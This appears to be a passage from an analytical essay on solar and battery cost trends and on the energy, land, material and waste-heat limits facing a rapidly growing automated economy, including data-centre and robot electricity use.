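These tests are fairly strong evidence, because the forecasts used only earlier data. However, Farmer and Lafond first removed 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster in 1970 would not have known which technologies to remove. This is less of a problem for solar forecasts today, because solar power has a long record.

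Using solar prices up to 2013, they predicted that panel prices would keep falling by about 10 percent a year, with a 5 percent chance of being higher in 2030 than in 2013. Over 13 years, their formula gives a typical fall of 73 percent, with a 95 percent range from a fall of 95 percent to a rise of nearly half. The 2025 price of 9 cents is about 94 percent below the cost that Kavlak and colleagues give for 2012, after inflation. This comparison mixes a cost with a price, but it suggests that the price fell to near the bottom of the predicted range.

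Official projections did far worse. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections from the kind of models that inform international climate reports. The projected fall in the cost of building solar systems between 2010 and 2020 averaged 2.6 percent a year, or 23 percent over the decade, and all the projections were below 6 percent a year. The cost actually fell by 15 percent a year, or 80 percent over the decade.

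Part of the reason is that modellers assumed minimum costs for solar, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them. Many models also assumed limits on how fast people could build solar farms. In 2015, the IEA similarly overestimated future solar costs. ITRPV calculates that a solar farm in a place with very little sun now produces electricity for about 6 cents per kWh, 25 to 30 percent less than the world average the IEA predicted for 2030. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) describes such underestimates of clean technologies as systematic.

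Way and colleagues used a version of Wright's law with no cost floors to forecast the cost of replacing fossil fuels. They estimated that doing so by about 2050 would save roughly $12 trillion in today's money compared with keeping the present energy system, at a discount rate of 1.4 percent. At 5 percent, it would save about $5 trillion. They estimated about an 80 percent chance that this fast transition would be cheaper. Their model assumes energy use grows by 2 percent a year, so it does not describe an economy in which machines multiply.

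Four years later, solar costs are at least as low as forecast. The forecast's 95 percent range for solar electricity in 2050, after a fast transition, was $2 to $40 per MWh. World benchmarks for 2023 and 2024 were already $36 to $37, inside that range. Growth looks less promising. In the fast transition, solar power keeps growing for about a decade at somewhat less than its historical rate of 44 percent a year, but the IEA forecasts that installed capacity will grow by only 19 percent in 2026. The cost forecasts depend on how much people build, so slower growth would also slow the fall in cost.

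Electricity from new solar farms may also have stopped getting cheaper for now. Philipps and Warmuth give a typical cost of about 4 euro cents per kWh in July 2026, no lower than the 2023 and 2024 benchmarks, although panel prices have more than halved since 2023. These cost estimates use different methods, so a small fall could have gone unnoticed. But a large fall in panel prices no longer makes solar electricity much cheaper.

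### Reasons to expect a slowdown

**Efficiency.** Ordinary silicon panels now convert about 23.5 percent of sunlight into electricity. Manufacturers expect 26.3 percent within ten years, which would lower the cost per watt by 11 percent if a square metre of panel cost the same. A single layer of silicon cannot physically convert much more than 29 percent. Tandem cells, which add a perovskite layer to the silicon, could reach 35 percent in the laboratory. If mass-produced panels matched that at the same cost per square metre, the cost per watt would fall by a third, about as much as Wright's law predicts for one and a third doublings of cumulative production. Any further fall would have to come from making each square metre more cheaply.

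**Materials.** The price of a panel cannot stay below the cost of its glass, aluminium, silicon and silver for long. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher at Imperial College London, told Quartz in 2021 that there could be "floors these prices smash into on their way down". Panel prices have fallen by more than half since then, and manufacturers have often found ways to use less of an expensive material. They expect the silver in the most common type of cell to fall from about 10 milligrams per watt to 6.3 within a decade, and copper could replace most of the silver in some other designs. But they can't make glass much thinner without more of it breaking, and heavy demand from an automated economy could raise the prices of several materials at once.

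Kavlak and colleagues' scenario for further savings is a reason not to assume that a floor is near. They calculated that with factories ten times as large, no rejects, and a 25 percent improvement in everything else, the cost would fall to 44 percent of its 2012 level. By 2025 the price was about 6 percent of the 2012 level.

**The rest of the solar farm.** A complete large system costs 50 to 56 cents per watt in Europe and Asia, and 90 cents to $1.10 in the United States. In a 53-cent system with 9-cent panels, the other 44 cents pay for mounts, cables, inverters, construction, permits and the developer's profit. If these other costs stayed the same while panels followed Wright's law, five doublings of cumulative production would reduce the panels to 2 cents and the system to 46, a fall of only 13 percent. Five more doublings would save less than 2 cents.

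The other costs have fallen too, partly because more efficient panels need less mounting for the same power. But many of them depend on steel, copper and labour, whose prices have no long-term downward trend. Land becomes more expensive as good sites fill up, and each new solar farm is worth less to a grid that already has plenty of power at midday.

**Finance.** Nearly all the cost of solar power comes before a panel produces anything, so the cost of the electricity depends heavily on the interest rate. Leaving out upkeep, a system that costs $530 per kilowatt, lasts 25 years and generates 1,300 kWh per kilowatt each year produces electricity for 2.3 cents per kWh at an interest rate of 3 percent, 3.2 cents at 6 percent, and 4.5 cents at 10 percent.

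### Which of these costs would automation reduce?

Robots have begun to install solar panels, though on a small scale. The American power company AES introduced a robot called Maximo in 2024. AES said Maximo installed panels in half the time and at half the cost of ordinary methods, and planned to use it for 100 MW of panels by 2025. In 2025 Australia's renewable energy agency gave Luminous Robotics A$4.9 million to use five of its robots at a 350 MW solar farm in New South Wales. Even if robots had placed every panel in both projects, the total would have been less than 0.1 percent of the 668 GW the world installed in 2025.

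These machines mostly lift panels into place, and people still do much of the other work. If lifting and fastening cost 2 cents per watt, halving that would cut the cost of a system priced at 53 cents per watt by only about 2 percent. Robots that also drove posts, laid cables and connected them would save more.

Full automation would cut costs much further, because labour is also part of the price of the steel, the inverters and the machines that make them. It could shrink most of the 44 cents that isn't spent on panels. The main exceptions are permits and payments for scarce things, such as good land, silver and copper ore. Developers' costs, permits, taxes and profit come to 10 to 11 cents more per watt in America than in Europe and Asia, which suggests how much rules and local conditions matter.

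Interest could add more to the cost of solar power than it does now. In von Neumann's model, the interest rate equals the maximum growth rate, because nobody would lend at a lower rate if they could earn more by building factories. Binder put the maximum at 37 percent a year for an economy running on solar panels and batteries at 2023 costs. At that interest rate, the $530 system would produce electricity for about 15 cents per kWh instead of 3.2. The equipment would have to cost about a fifth as much to offset this. High interest would also favour cheap, short-lived panels like the ones Binder designed, because electricity produced in the twentieth year would be worth almost nothing to an investor today.

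### Batteries and round-the-clock power

Batteries have been getting cheaper by close to 10 percent a year for decades, about as fast as solar power. In BloombergNEF's December 2025 survey, the average lithium-ion pack cost $108 per kWh, down from $115 a year earlier. Packs for stationary storage, which don't need to be light, cost $70 per kWh.

These prices can be used to estimate roughly what constant power costs at a sunny site. In the solar-and-battery system described earlier, factories receive 80 percent of the electricity that the panels generate. Delivering 1 kilowatt all year takes 8,760 kWh, so the panels have to generate 10,950 kWh. If each kilowatt of panels generates 2,000 kWh a year, this takes about 5.5 kilowatts of panels, which cost $2,900. Batteries supply the factories for 15 hours a day, so they need to hold 15 kWh. The table assumes that the rest of the battery system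 costs as much as the packs, that the interest rate is 6 percent, and that the panels last 25 years and the batteries 20.

| | Packs at $115 per kWh | Packs at $70 per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Panels and the rest of the solar farm | $2,900 | $2,900 |
| Batteries | $3,450 | $2,100 |
| Total for 1 kilowatt of constant power | $6,350 | $5,000 |
| Cost per kWh delivered | 6.0 cents | 4.7 cents |

The same solar farm without batteries would produce electricity for about 2.1 cents, so constant power costs two to three times as much. The figures for a real project are similar. In January 2025, the developer Masdar announced that it would build 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries in Abu Dhabi to supply 1 GW around the clock. It expected to spend about $6 billion, or $6,000 per kilowatt of constant supply.

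This supports Philipps and Warmuth's view that solar power with batteries can already compete with other new power stations, at least in deserts. But the estimate leaves out maintenance, taxes, long power lines and backup power for several cloudy days in a row. It would also be much too low for northern Europe, where panels receive about half as much sun over the year and very little in winter.

Cheaper batteries would now reduce the cost of constant solar power more than cheaper panels would. Halving the panel price from 9 cents would save about 0.2 cents per kWh, while halving the cost of the battery system would save 1 to 1.7 cents.

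### Does a low price imply a high energy return?

A company that covers its costs can't spend more on energy than it earns from its products, so a low price limits how much energy went into a solar farm. If the whole $530 per kilowatt were spent on electricity at 6 cents per kWh, it would buy about 8,800 kWh. In average sunshine, a kilowatt of panels generates about 35,000 kWh over 30 years, allowing for ageing, so the EROI would have to be at least 4.

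But the limit depends on what kind of energy the manufacturers buy. Coal at $100 a tonne costs only 1.3 cents per kWh of heat, so $530 would buy about 41,000 kWh. A solar farm that used that much coal would have an EROI below 1 when its output counts as plain electricity. So a solar farm could have a low price and still be an energy sink, if the energy that went into the panels was cheap enough. The evidence that solar farms aren't energy sinks comes from inventories that measure the energy directly.

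Changes in price are also a poor guide to changes in EROI. The panel price more than halved after 2023, but nothing suggests that factories needed half as much energy. In the long run, embodied energy has fallen by about 12 percent with each doubling. Over ten doublings, that reduces it to 28 percent of its starting level, while the price falls to 5 percent. Most of the savings must therefore have come from things other than energy, such as labour, equipment and profit margins.

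Cheap or subsidised coal power can't explain why the price of Chinese panels fell from more than $1 per watt to 9 cents, though some critics say it is the only reason the panels are cheap. Making the silicon and cells for a kilowatt of panels takes about 260 kWh of electricity. If factories paid 4 cents per kWh for power that really cost 8, the subsidy would be about $10 per kilowatt, or 1 cent per watt, which is a noticeable part of the 9-cent price.

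The effect on the whole solar farm could be larger. Building the farm would take about 1,600 kWh per kilowatt of capacity if all the energy came as electricity. The same subsidy would then be worth 6.4 cents per watt, or 12 percent of the system's cost. Removing the subsidy would make solar electricity somewhat more expensive but would not change its EROI, which doesn't depend on the price of energy.

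As critics point out, coal supplies much of the energy used to make today's panels. But using those 1,600 kWh to help build a solar farm yields about 35,000 kWh, far more than sending them straight to customers would. Factories could also buy solar power instead of coal power. If round-the-clock solar electricity cost 6 cents per kWh and coal power cost 4, the switch would add about 3 cents per watt, or 6 percent, to the cost of a solar farm.

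## How much energy would machines need, and how much can the Earth supply?

An automated economy would probably use much more energy to process materials than to run its robots and computers. Solar panels could supply many times the world's present energy use, but an economy that doubled every two years would need all of Earth's land within about 17 years. It would run into material shortages and heat problems before then.

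### One robot and its computer

A robot that draws 1 kilowatt all year uses 8,760 kWh, which costs about €350 at 4 euro cents per kWh. Binder estimates that the same robot does about $260,000 of work a year, so its electricity would be a tiny expense even at ten times the price.

A human body uses about 100 watts, but people work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Each hour of human work therefore takes about 0.44 kWh of food energy, while an hour of robot work takes 1 kWh.

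The robot also needs computing. Binder assumes a server that draws 12 kilowatts and has 30 times the computing power of a human brain, so each working robot needs a thirtieth of a server, or 0.4 kilowatts. This is the least certain figure here, because estimates of the brain's computing power vary by a factor of 10,000. If the robot needed a hundred times as much computing, that computing would draw 40 kilowatts. At 6 cents per kWh, it would cost $21,000 a year, still far less than the value of the work.

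Building the robot takes about 13,000 kWh, based on the rough price-to-energy conversion applied earlier to robot installers. That averages 0.33 kW over 40,000 hours of work. The same conversion gives about 180,000 kWh for a $425,000 server and its share of the data centre. The server estimate is probably too high, because chip prices include large profits.

| | Average power per working robot (kW) |
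|---|---|
| Running the robot | 1.00 |
| Running its share of a server | 0.40 |
| Building the robot | 0.33 |
| Building its share of a server, over five years | 0.14 |
| Total | 1.87 |

Running the machines takes about three times as much energy as building them. But if the number of robots and servers doubled every year, most would be nearly new, and building them would take about as much energy as running them.

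The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. If each works 2,000 hours a year, replacing all of them at 1.87 kWh an hour would take about 13,000 TWh a year. World electricity consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so replacing human labour at its present scale would take a little under half of that.

The equipment that workers operate uses far more energy than the workers themselves. The aluminium made in one smelting pot each year embodies 62 million MJ, an average of about 2,000 kilowatts. Ten robots tending that pot day and night, with their computers, would add only 1 percent. Fast growth would increase the share of energy that goes into materials, because machinery and buildings take large amounts of metal and cement. Computing could still become the largest use of energy if an automated economy needed far more thinking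 than its human workers used to do.

### How much electricity do data centres use?

Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.7 percent of the world's electricity, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Their consumption grew by 17 percent that year, and consumption by AI-focused centres grew by 50 percent. The IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, while its November forecast was about 1,000 TWh (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). In the United States, data centres could use 9 to 17 percent of all electricity generated by 2030, according to an industry research institute cited in *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026).

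The energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. The IEA calculates that answering all the world's internet searches with simple AI text would take less than 4 TWh a year. But video generation and AI agents, which carry out long tasks, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text, so total consumption keeps rising as people give AI more demanding work. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware becomes about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, while the power capacity of the largest data centre has been doubling every ten months.

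If data centres' total electricity use doubled every year, it would match the whole world's 2025 electricity use within six years. The IEA expects only one doubling in five years, because grid connections, transformers, gas turbines and memory chips are in short supply. These shortages are more relevant to the next few years than to a fully automated economy, which could build more factories to make the scarce equipment.

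### Why new AI sites often burn gas

Kitson reports that the IEA expects gas to supply about 60 percent of the electricity for American data centres by 2030, and coal to supply nearly half of the electricity for Chinese AI centres. It expects renewables to supply about 70 percent in the European Union. In *Powering Data*, Kim, Behar and colleagues (2026) project that renewables will supply over half of data-centre power worldwide by 2030. That is hard to reconcile with the IEA's figures, since most large data centres are in the United States and China.

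Technology companies signed about 40 percent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. But a company can match its yearly consumption with solar contracts and still depend on gas or coal plants at night.

The world has enough solar power for this purpose. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that solar output will rise by more than 600 TWh each year, which is more than all the electricity data centres used in 2025. The difficulty is getting constant power to a particular site quickly. Developers who face long waits for a grid connection often plan their own gas plants. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, counts 47 GW of such projects in the United States, though construction has started on only about a fifth of them. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site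 gas capacity worldwide by 2030.

Operators will pay a good deal extra for electricity that arrives a few months sooner, because idle computers are expensive. Binder's server costs about $35,000 for each kilowatt it draws. If it stays useful for five years, a year without power wastes $7,000 per kilowatt. Solar panels and batteries that supply a constant kilowatt at a sunny site would cost less, between $5,000 and $6,350.

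Solar power also needs a lot of land. Supplying 1 GW around the clock takes about 5.5 GW of panels, which would occupy roughly 70 square kilometres if they covered a third of the site. That much land is hard to find near cities, and Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 large AI centres under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

Policy has also favoured gas. The American Action Forum, an advocacy group, links the shift towards fossil fuels in planned American power stations to the repeal of clean-energy tax credits and to demand from AI.

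Gas may not be much faster, however. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, and manufacturers can't keep up. The power AI servers draw can also swing by more than half their capacity within a second, so a site with its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, according to the IEA. Batteries can smooth these swings, and the IEA expects data centres to install 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030.

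Timing and location therefore explain most of the preference for gas. Data is cheap to send by cable, so an automated economy could put many of its computers beside solar panels in deserts.

### How much land is there?

The world uses about 18 TW of energy. Binder estimates that his thin-film panels would supply about 6,000 TW if they covered all land. This is about 333 times present use, or a little over eight doublings. The estimate assumes good sunshine everywhere, including Antarctica, and leaves no room for forests, farms or cities. However, the ratio may understate how much fuel the panels could replace, because it compares electricity with primary energy, and a unit of electricity can often replace two or three units of fuel.

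| Share of land covered | Output (TW) | Multiple of present use | Years to reach it at 3% growth | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 3 | 41 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 300 | 17 | 95 | 8 | 4 |
| 10% | 600 | 33 | 119 | 10 | 5 |
| 30% | 1,800 | 100 | 156 | 13 | 7 |
| 100% | 6,000 | 333 | 197 | 17 | 8 |

At ordinary growth rates, land would not limit solar power for a long time. The IEA expects world electricity use to nearly double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*. At the growth rates Binder considers possible, the limit is near, and using more land would delay it very little. Expanding solar panels from a tenth of the land to all of it allows only 3.3 more doublings of output, and covering every ocean with floating panels would add fewer than two.

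Ordinary solar farms produce about a third as much per square metre of land as the table assumes, because they leave gaps between rows. They would need about 1 percent of the world's land to supply 18 TW. They still use land much more efficiently than fuel crops do. Brazil planted 90,000 square kilometres of sugar cane in 2018, which provided 580 TWh of primary energy as ethanol and electricity, according to *The overestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* (Belançon, 2018). In good sunshine, solar farms on the same area would generate about 9,700 TWh.

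How much land people would give up is harder to estimate. Hein and Rudelle use a 2015 study by Deng and others that allowed for competing uses of land. It put the limit for all renewable energy at 200,000 to 1 million TWh a year, or 23 to 114 TW. Even the upper figure is less than three doublings above present use. These estimates depend on judgements about which land people would want to keep for other purposes, so higher energy prices could raise them. But a society that valued its farmland and wilderness would probably accept a limit closer to 114 TW than to 6,000 TW.

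### Would materials run out first?

Binder compared the materials in his solar power system with the world's reserves, the known amounts that can be mined profitably today. The table shows, based on his figures, the output at which each reserve would run out if nothing else used the material.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Output when reserves run out (TW) |
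|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | at most 0.19 | 60 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | 540 |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 |
| Iron | 2,750 | 87,000 | 3,200 |

The light-absorbing perovskite layers contain caesium and iodine. Factories could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks engineers could design perovskites without caesium. Reserves also grow when prices rise, because poorer deposits become worth mining.

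Binder's figures suggest copper would become scarce before panels covered most of the land, which is earlier than he says. Even counting less certain and less profitable deposits, he lists 1,500 million tonnes of copper, enough for about 1,700 TW, with panels on 28 percent of the land. Aluminium could replace much of the copper in cables and motors, though the wires would need to be thicker.

His panels last only a year, so recycling is essential. If recyclers lost 5 percent of the copper each year at an output of 1,000 TW, miners would have to supply 44 million tonnes a year to replace it. That would exhaust today's reserves within about 22 years, even if building the system had used none of them.

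Silver is the tightest limit on ordinary silicon panels. In 2018, Belançon calculated that these panels used 25 kilograms of silver per megawatt, so making 100 GW of them a year took a tenth of the silver mined worldwide. He doubted that manufacturers could cut silver use or expand production much further, which would have limited the world to 2,500 GW of panels. The world passed that total in 2025, by which time manufacturers had cut silver use to about 10 kilograms per megawatt.

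Belançon underestimated the industry, but a solar economy still couldn't rely on silver alone. Generating 18 TW in average sunshine would take about 120 TW of rated capacity. Even at the 6.3 kilograms per megawatt that manufacturers expect within a decade, those panels would contain about 760,000 tonnes of silver, or about 24 years of world supply. Copper would have to replace most of the silver in the contacts.

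Solar farms also use copper in cables and transformers. If these needed 3 kilograms of copper per kilowatt of panels, building enough farms to produce an average of about 50 TW would use up today's copper reserves. A system built from ordinary panels would therefore have to switch from copper to aluminium much earlier than Binder's design would.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. The physicist Tom Murphy (not the Murphy of the EROI comparisons) popularised the argument that if energy use kept growing by 2.3 percent a year, or about tenfold a century, this heat alone would make the Earth uninhabitable within a few centuries.

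A planet warms until it radiates as much heat as it receives, and the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The Earth absorbs about 239 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, and its average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. If people release a further F watts per square metre, the new temperature is roughly

T = 288 × (1 + F/239)^(1/4).

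| Years from now | Energy use (TW) | Heat released (W/m²) | Warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.035 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 180 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 18,000 | 35 | 10 |
| 400 | 180,000 | 353 | 73 |

The average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water after just over 400 years. The formula underestimates the warming long before then, because it leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. A doubling of carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 watts per square metre, and climate scientists expect it to cause about 3 °C of warming. At that ratio, the warming after 200 years would be nearly 3 °C instead of 1.1 °C.

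An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach 1,800 TW in less than seven years. Waste heat is therefore a practical problem for very fast growth if the energy comes from fusion, fission or fossil fuels.

Economists reply that the value of output can grow without energy use growing. Murphy answers that energy would then shrink to a negligible share of income and become so cheap that one person could buy all of it, which he considers absurd. But if other inputs couldn't easily replace energy, it would become more expensive. Even so, the economists' reply barely applies to an economy that grows by building more machines.

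Hein and Rudelle combine the two effects. They assume that growth must stop once the planet has warmed by 7 °C, and that greenhouse gases have already caused 2 °C of this. With unlimited energy from fusion or a similar source, GDP could then rise about 7,000-fold, which takes 447 years at 2 percent growth. With renewables alone, it could rise 14-fold, which takes 134 years. The 7,000-fold rise depends on GDP partly decoupling from energy use, which rises only about 400-fold. The 7 °C limit is extremely permissive. Research they cite suggests that some regions would then be too hot for people to survive outdoors for long.

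### Do solar panels heat the planet?

Solar power adds much less heat than fusion because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. A panel turns some of that sunlight into electricity, which becomes heat wherever people use it, so the total heat stays the same if the panel absorbs as much light as the ground did. A fusion plant releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in its fuel. If it turned 40 percent of that energy into electricity, each watt of electricity would add 2.5 watts of heat.

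Solar panels are darker than much of the land they cover, so they add heat, which Hein and Rudelle treat as zero. Suppose a bright desert reflects 35 percent of sunlight and a panel reflects 10 percent. With average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre, each square metre of panel absorbs 50 watts more than the desert did and supplies 40 watts of electricity. Each watt of electricity therefore adds 1.25 watts of heat, half as much as fusion. On dark ground that reflects 15 percent, it adds 0.25 watts.

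This hardly matters for present needs. If the ground reflects 25 percent of sunlight on average, panels on 1 percent of all land would warm the planet by less than 0.1 °C, even with climate feedbacks. But panels on a tenth of the land would warm it by about 0.7 °C, and panels on all of it by about 7 °C. These estimates are somewhat high, because clouds and air absorb part of the light that the ground reflects. They still imply that the planet would become dangerously hot well before panels covered all the land. Building on dark ground would reduce the warming, as would panels that reflect the infrared light they can't use.

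People could also offset waste heat by blocking some sunlight. Hein and Rudelle cite an estimate that space mirrors with a total mass of about 10 million tonnes could block 2 percent of sunlight. That would offset roughly 2,400 TW of waste heat, but an economy already close to the waste-heat limit could only about double its energy use as a result.

### Solar power in space

A panel facing the Sun above the atmosphere receives 1,365 watts per square metre with almost no interruption, nearly seven times the average at a sunny site on the ground. The panel needs no land and little storage. A satellite could convert the electricity to microwaves and beam them to a receiver on Earth.

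Space solar power is still experimental in 2026, and no orbital power station supplies an electricity grid. In 2023, the California Institute of Technology transmitted a small amount of power wirelessly in orbit and detected the beam on Earth. A large system would need far more launches, or factories in space like the one NASA studied for the Moon.

Beamed power avoids the limit on land but not the limit on heat. The energy would otherwise have missed the Earth, so every watt that people use adds a watt of heat, and losses in the air and at the receiver add more. To avoid this, machines would have to use the energy in space. Computing is well suited to this because satellites can send back the results without the heat. The company Starcloud put an AI chip into orbit in November 2025 to test the idea.
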